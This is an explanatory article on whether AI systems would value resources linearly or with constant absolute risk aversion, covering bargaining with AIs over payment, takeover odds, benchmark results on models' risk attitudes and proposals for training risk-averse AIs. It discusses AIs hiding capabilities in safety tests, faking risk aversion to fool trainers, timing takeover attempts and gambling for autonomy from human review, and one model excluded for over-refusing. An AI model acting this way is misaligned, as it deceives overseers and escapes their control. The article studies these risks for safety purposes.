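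In other circumstances, an AI benefits from seeming weak. In Mohseni's model, if people would halt an AI they knew was highly capable, and capable AIs are not too common, then every capable AI hides its abilities when doing so has little downside and is hard to detect. Even aligned AIs do this if they value continuing to operate, so concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. An AI might therefore try to look weak in safety tests and strong in negotiations about payment.

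### What the payment would buy

People also have to consider what the AI would do with its share. Making paperclips would use up resources but cause no further harm. An AI might instead want something that people find abhorrent, such as creating beings that suffer. Redwood Research thinks most goals an AI might have would be unrelated to human values, but that whether the goals are abhorrent matters more for deals than whether the AI has diminishing returns to resources.

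Abhorrent goals narrow the bargaining range, but a deal can still be possible because the AI would pursue those goals on a larger scale if it won. With p = 10% and b = 20%, people would normally give up as much as 30 percent of resources to avoid a fight. Suppose each unit the AI controls does them harm equivalent to losing three more units. Fighting is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 − 0.2 = 0.4 to them, and they would give up at most 15 percent, since 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 is also 0.4. A linear AI with no fighting costs of its own would accept anything above 10 percent, which leaves room for a deal between 10 and 15 percent. Many people might still refuse, because they would be knowingly providing resources for the harm instead of running a risk of it.

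## Whether AI systems would value resources linearly

An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) might keep the peace in exchange for a few hundred dollars, while a linear agent would want half the universe. A future AI system could resemble either, depending on how developers train it, what it ends up wanting, and perhaps how it competes with other systems.

### Reward and resources

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the most reward on average. This makes training linear in reward but not necessarily in resources, because the developer decides how reward depends on resources. Suppose a trading system can take $40 or an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its reward is the number of dollars it earns, training favours the gamble, which has an average reward of 50. If its reward is the square root of that number, training favours the $40, which gives a reward of about 6.3,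 compared with an average of 5 for the gamble.

Language models often train on tasks that they either pass or fail, which puts no pressure on their attitudes to risk. Forethought points out that when only two rewards are possible, linear and risk-averse agents would both maximise the chance of the higher one. It expects future training to include more graded tasks, such as running a business for profit. Rewarding profit dollar for dollar would encourage risk neutrality in money, at least over the sums that occur in training.

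A trained system may also not care about reward, or may care about it only in situations like those it trained in, as with the system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. So reinforcement learning makes linear preferences possible, and likely for some reward schemes, but does not guarantee them.

### Agents that can run out

Even an agent whose reward counts every dollar equally won't always choose the gamble with the highest average payoff, because a loss may stop it from earning anything more. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that adds up its rewards over a fixed number of rounds, must stop if its budget reaches zero, and can't lose more than it holds.

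In one of their examples, the agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The golden coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it is worth nothing on average. But in the last round, an agent with $1 should flip the golden coin, because silver would leave it with $2, while gold would leave it with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. With three rounds to play, it should still start with gold, which leads to $6.88 on average, against $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time guarantees $11. Starting with gold ruins the agent half the time and otherwise leads to about $20 on average, so it should start with silver.

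Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Under conditions they specify, an agent with few resources plays safe when many rounds remain and gambles when few do. An agent with enough resources picks the action with the highest average reward. The agent's objective is always linear, so its caution or recklessness comes entirely from its resources and the number of rounds left.

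We can't infer an AI system's preferences from the risks it takes alone. A system that is cautious while it has few resources may become risk-neutral once it has many, without any change in what it wants. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has few decisions left to make and little to lose, so it may gamble more than its preferences alone would suggest.

The model also shows why penalties may fail to prevent harm to others. Suppose an assistant has one more answer to give and will lose its last 10 points if the user walks away. It may choose an answer with a 5 percent chance of doing the user 100 points of harm, because it can lose only 10 points itself. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points would not change this, so the developer has to raise the reward for a safe answer instead.

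As an illustration, the researchers tested a few language models on the coin game. When told to think for as long as they needed, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose gold with three rounds to play and silver with ten. Two models without extended reasoning chose silver both times, as did the other three when told to think briefly. The models are old and the test was very small, but the results suggest that better reasoning can make a system more willing to exploit its limited liability.

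### Simple goals

Another reason to expect linearity is that training may favour simple goals, and "make more of x" is about as simple as a goal can be. If x takes matter to make, an agent with this goal can use any amount of matter. But "finish the task" is just as simple, and an agent with that goal runs out of uses for resources.

Even among agents that want more of x, the linear ones have only a slight advantage in simplicity. Forethought compares two agents that care only about paperclips, one with utility w over its wealth and the other with 1 − exp(−αw), which is only slightly more complicated. Researchers have found that neural networks favour functions that are simple by several formal measures, but Forethought doubts that anyone can yet say which of the two agents would count as simpler.

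Carl Shulman has claimed that most utility functions lead to risk aversion in resources. The claim is easiest to defend for utility functions with a ceiling, since an agent with one must prefer some sure amount to an even chance of any prize, however large. But a ceiling as high as 10⁸⁰ units would hardly restrain the agent. The word "most" is also hard to interpret because developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad's Dreamland makes counts of reward functions hard to trust for the same reason.

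### Many bets and many copies

An agent that is risk-averse about one gamble may want to take a hundred of them. Suppose 100 copies of an AI can each take $40 or an even chance of $100, the gambles are independent, and each copy cares about their combined total. If they all take the $40, they get $4,000. If they all gamble, they get $5,000 on average and have about a 97 percent chance of getting more than $4,000.

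With square-root utility, a single copy on its own would take the $40. But the copies together prefer the gambles, which have an expected utility of 70.6, against 63.2 if every copy takes the $40. They can all choose to gamble without communicating if each reasons that the others will choose as it does. A long series of bets by one agent can have the same effect, so philosophers have argued that reasonable agents should act almost risk-neutrally when they face enough independent choices.

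The argument fails for CARA agents. When gambles are independent, the expectation of exp(−α × total) is the product of the separate expectations, so the certainty equivalent of 100 gambles is 100 times that of one. With α = 0.01, each gamble is worth $37.99 and all 100 are worth $3,799, so the copies take the $4,000. Forethought cites Paul Samuelson's 1963 version of this result, that an agent which would refuse a bet at every level of wealth should refuse any number of independent repetitions. Refusing a gamble that does better 97 percent of the time looks foolish, but the same preferences keep a CARA agent from reasoning its way to risk neutrality.

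For other risk-averse agents, the argument matters less for takeover than for ordinary business. If a million copies join one rebellion, they all win or all lose, so there are no independent outcomes to average over. The argument would apply to takeover only if the copies believed that many similar AIs in separate places were making separate attempts, and cared about the total.

### Becoming linear in order to bargain

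An AI might also change its own preferences. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström argued in 2020 that an advanced AI could have a reason to modify its utility function so that it could bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. Other agents would have to observe the change at least partly, or they wouldn't respond to it.

Under Nash's bargaining solution, the square-root agent that got 33.3 of 100 units against a linear agent would get 50 if it became linear too. If its utility were instead the square of its share, it would get 66.7, provided the two agents had to agree on a fixed division. If they could also agree on a lottery, it would get a 50% chance of all 100 units, which averages 50, the same as a linear agent gets.

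However, becoming linear also changes the choices the agent makes after the deal. Suppose the newly linear agent stakes all 50 of its units on a coin with a 51 percent chance of doubling them. By the original square-root standard, that bet is worth 5.1, less than the 5.8 the agent would have had from keeping its preferences and accepting 33.3 units. It would do better to appoint a linear negotiator for one deal or commit to refusing low offers. Bargaining pressure therefore gives an agent more reason to appear linear than to become linear permanently.

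### Competition

Competition could instead remove linear agents and leave those that follow the Kelly rule. If a million linear agents kept staking everything on the 51 percent coin, we would expect only one or two to have anything left after 20 rounds. The chance that even one would have anything left after 40 rounds is about 2 in a million.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied this kind of selection in asset markets. In 1992, they showed that when investors save the same fraction of their wealth, those who maximise expected log wealth with accurate beliefs eventually dominate. In later work, they let agents choose how much to save and insure against every risk. Among risk-averse agents, survival depended on patience and accurate beliefs, not on how risk-averse they were. So market selection doesn't always favour logarithmic utility, but the later result doesn't cover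 linear agents.

Market selection is also weak protection against an AI that seeks power, because it works over many rounds and a successful takeover needs only one. Developers also decide which systems to copy, and may choose those that earned the most on average in a short test.

### What language models do when tested

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured current language models' attitudes to risk. In the basic test, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was indifferent at about 7.6 tokens, so it was risk-averse. GPT-5.6 was indifferent at about 9.5, which is what a risk-neutral agent would score when the sure offers come in whole tokens.

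Most of the newest models stayed close to risk-neutral in realistic scenarios too. In one scenario, an AI could make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on a framework that would allow either 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 accepted 14 for certain instead of the gamble, and wrote that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. It was strongly risk-averse in 6 of the 13 realistic scenarios. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their analysis.

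Money produced a different pattern. The researchers offered gambles that paid half or one and a half times their average, with averages from $10 to $10 million. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, remained nearly risk-neutral throughout. Four frontier models grew more cautious as the stakes rose:

| Model | Discount on the average at $10 | Discount at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
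| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

These models aren't linear in money, but they are far from CARA. A CARA agent that valued the $10 gamble at 5 percent below its average would have an α of about 0.04. It would value the $10 million gamble at only a few dollars more than its worst outcome of $5 million, a 50 percent discount. An agent with log utility and no other wealth would discount the gamble by 13 percent at every scale.

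It is unclear whether the answers reveal what the models want. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more consistent because they apply a single procedure, calculating the average and choosing the larger number. Most of the older models also calculated the average correctly, but details of the story more often led them to choose against it. A student who computes an expected value in an exam may still buy insurance, and a model that does the same calculation may have no stable preference about money. The researchers add that they tested only even chances, couldn't separate dislike of risk from the declining usefulness of a good as one has more of it, and don't know whether answers to lottery questions predict what a model does as an agent.

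### From small bets to cosmic ones

Testing an agent's choices over millions of dollars can't establish how it would choose over galaxies. A CARA agent with a small enough α would look almost linear in such a test, even though a large enough prize would reveal that its utility is bounded.

An agent can also look safe but be dangerous. Suppose its utility is 1 − exp(−0.01w) plus a very small linear term, w/10²⁰. It would take $500 for certain over an even chance of $10 million, or of any prize up to about 10²⁰ dollars, roughly a million times the world's yearly output. Yet it would gamble for control of the universe. Questions in which even the worst outcome is large could expose the linear term. Offered $9 million for certain or an even chance of $5 million or $15 million, the agent would gamble, because the exponential part of its utility is almost constant at these amounts and the linear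 term determines the choice. A true CARA agent, which lacks the linear term, would take the $9 million.

Kristina Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 whether risk aversion that language models learn at low stakes carries over to very high ones. According to Forethought, whose researchers took part in the work, it did so substantially but imperfectly with several training methods. That is encouraging, because the models could have learned a rule that applied only to small sums. But nobody can offer a model a real prize of that size, so the experiments test only what models say about huge gambles. A system with its own plans might act differently from how it answers.

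### Training CARA preferences

Forethought's proposal does not depend on what systems are like by default. Developers could state in a system's written guidelines that it should be risk-averse, train it on documents that describe AIs as risk-averse, or reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions. In an experiment that Forethought cites, a single pass through 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose risk-aversely and describe itself as risk-averse.

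Forethought's more ambitious methods use real payments. In resource lottery training, the AI chooses between gambles over money or compute, and developers reward the choice that a CARA agent with the target α would make. They then run the lottery and let the AI spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

Training an agent to have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) requires prizes large enough that a CARA agent and a linear agent would often choose differently. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a 50% chance of $10 is worth $4.88 to the CARA agent and $5 to the linear one, so they disagree only about sure offers between those amounts. A 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $69 to the CARA agent and $500 to the linear one.

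Choices based on constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) are easier to grade than other risk-averse choices because the trainer doesn't need to know how much wealth the AI thinks it has. An agent with square-root utility and no wealth should take $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, but should gamble if it already has $1,000. A CARA agent should make the same choice in both cases.

Payment-augmented reinforcement learning builds the same preferences into ordinary training. The developer leaves the rewards alone but also pays the AI, choosing each payment so that equal rewards add equal CARA utility. Ignoring discounting, an AI with wealth A that earns reward r receives

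P = −ln(1 − β × r × exp(αA))/α,

where β sets the scale of the payments. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, an AI that starts with nothing gets $10.54 for its first unit of reward, $11.78 for its second and $13.35 for its third. Four units for certain would bring it $51. An even chance of eight units or none would bring it $161 or nothing, about $80 on average. Both options have an expected reward of four, so training treats them as equally good. An AI that learns to pursue the payments therefore learns that $51 for certain is as good as an even chance of $161, which is the CARA valuation. The training is still linear in reward, but the agent it favours is risk-averse in money.

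The method needs tasks with more than two possible rewards, because with only two the AI never has to trade risk against expected reward. Forethought suggests that developers could create enough variation by penalizing long answers or letting the AI bet on its own success.

Developers don't have to hit an exact α. Payments are still affordable at an α of 10⁻⁶, and the temptation to steal small sums sets the upper limit. In Forethought's example, an agent chooses between a 51 percent chance of being paid $394 and a 99 percent chance of stealing $10, and it steals once α exceeds about 0.07. If it thought people were 90 percent likely to pay, the limit would be about 0.24. The workable range therefore covers more than four orders of magnitude, and developers can extend it by becoming more trustworthy.

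### Would the training survive misalignment?

Developers most need an AI to be risk-averse when the rest of its training has failed, but in that case it's hard to be confident that the training for risk aversion succeeded. An AI that already wanted all the universe's resources could answer as a risk-averse AI would, accept its payments, and wait for a chance to take more.

Forethought replies that risk aversion is easier to train than good values. An AI that wants paperclips is tolerable if it is risk-averse about them, and developers can score choices between gambles exactly, while they can't always tell whether a million lines of code follow their instructions. Risk aversion may also be quick to learn, so an AI might acquire it before it understands its situation well enough to deceive its trainers. Forethought conjectures that the training would also change the AI's underlying goals. An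 AI that stayed linear in paperclips but acted risk-aversely would have to be irrational or badly wrong about what money can buy, and either fault would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

This last argument has a gap. An AI that is rational, well informed and values paperclips linearly can still choose risk-averse answers because it has worked out that they score well. Forethought acknowledges that an ambitious system of this kind would try to fake risk aversion. It proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000, which would catch a system that had learned a narrow rule but probably not one that was pretending.

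### Would the agents be too cautious?

CARA agents would give up a lot to avoid very unlikely disasters, which could also make them disobedient. If such an agent cared about human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly help people enormously but would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. Forethought considers the possibility that such an agent would try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate.

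Paying the agent reduces this problem. An agent that can spend its wages during a catastrophe can soften the outcome, and it values this almost as much as preventing the catastrophe. If it is 90 percent sure it could do this, only a tenth of the added risk counts fully, so it will follow instructions that multiply the risk by up to about ten. It would need to be 99.9 percent sure to follow an instruction that raised a tiny risk a thousandfold. Forethought concludes that developers shouldn't combine CARA preferences with a goal of maximising welfare, and should aim for agents that follow instructions within fixed limits.

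Another worry is that a risk-averse agent would make a poor manager of a company or research programme, where good decisions involve risk. Its employer can address this through pay. Hedge fund traders are risk-averse about their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to be closer to risk-neutral with the fund's money. But as with paying for safety research, this works only where the employer can tell good work from bad.

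### Would it be better to let linear AIs fail?

Some critics prefer risk-neutral AIs because such AIs would attempt takeover early, when they were likely to fail, and a failed attempt would alert everyone to the danger. Risk-averse AIs might wait until they were almost sure to win.

Suppose later systems would have a 30 percent chance of taking over. If a linear AI attempts a takeover now with a 1 percent chance of success, and its failure alarms people enough to reduce the later risk to 20 percent, the total risk falls to 20.8 percent. If people respond weakly and the later risk falls only to 29.5 percent, the total rises to 30.2 percent. An attempt that got far enough to convince people of the danger would probably also have had a better chance of success. If that chance were 10 percent, the later risk would have to fall below about 22 percent for the total risk to decrease.

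The outcome depends on how people would react. A company could keep a failed takeover attempt quiet, and the AI could explain it away as a mistake or an effort to help. A risk-averse AI could reveal its goals without an attack if developers gave it a small sum and watched what it bought. It could also report security flaws and monitor other systems. But an AI spending its payment on paperclips is less alarming than an attempted takeover. Developers might also retrain the system until it stopped accepting such offers, which could select for systems that hide their goals better.

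A weakness of the proposal is that a CARA agent could wait until it thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid, at which point no payment would deter it. The case for CARA training therefore depends on the useful work that people could buy from risk-averse systems before then, including help with aligning their successors.

### Which bargaining advantages would remain

A CARA agent with utility 1 − exp(−α(v(x) + m)) would keep most of what makes linear agents easy to deal with. It has no wealth effects, a large enough payment can make up for any loss, and it reports its values honestly under VCG. A sure payment of 10 units raises its certainty equivalent by exactly 10, even if the rest of its wealth is uncertain. So two such agents can still decide separately who uses a dataset and how to divide the gain.

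They can also gain by sharing risk. If one agent with α = 0.01 has a 50% chance of receiving 100 units, that chance is worth 38 units to it. If it splits the payoff equally with a second agent with the same α, each share is worth 21.9 units, for a total of 43.8.

CARA agents would lose the advantages that depend on risk neutrality. They would exaggerate their values under the expected-externality mechanism, refuse side bets with very high stakes, and get a smaller share when bargaining with a linear agent.

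Training might also produce an agent with utility v(x) + 1 − exp(−αm), for which no amount of money would compensate for some losses. When x is fixed, this agent and the first make identical choices between gambles over money. But the first would break a promise for a large enough payment, while the second might never do so. Developers could tell which one they had trained only by offering choices that trade money against something else the system values.
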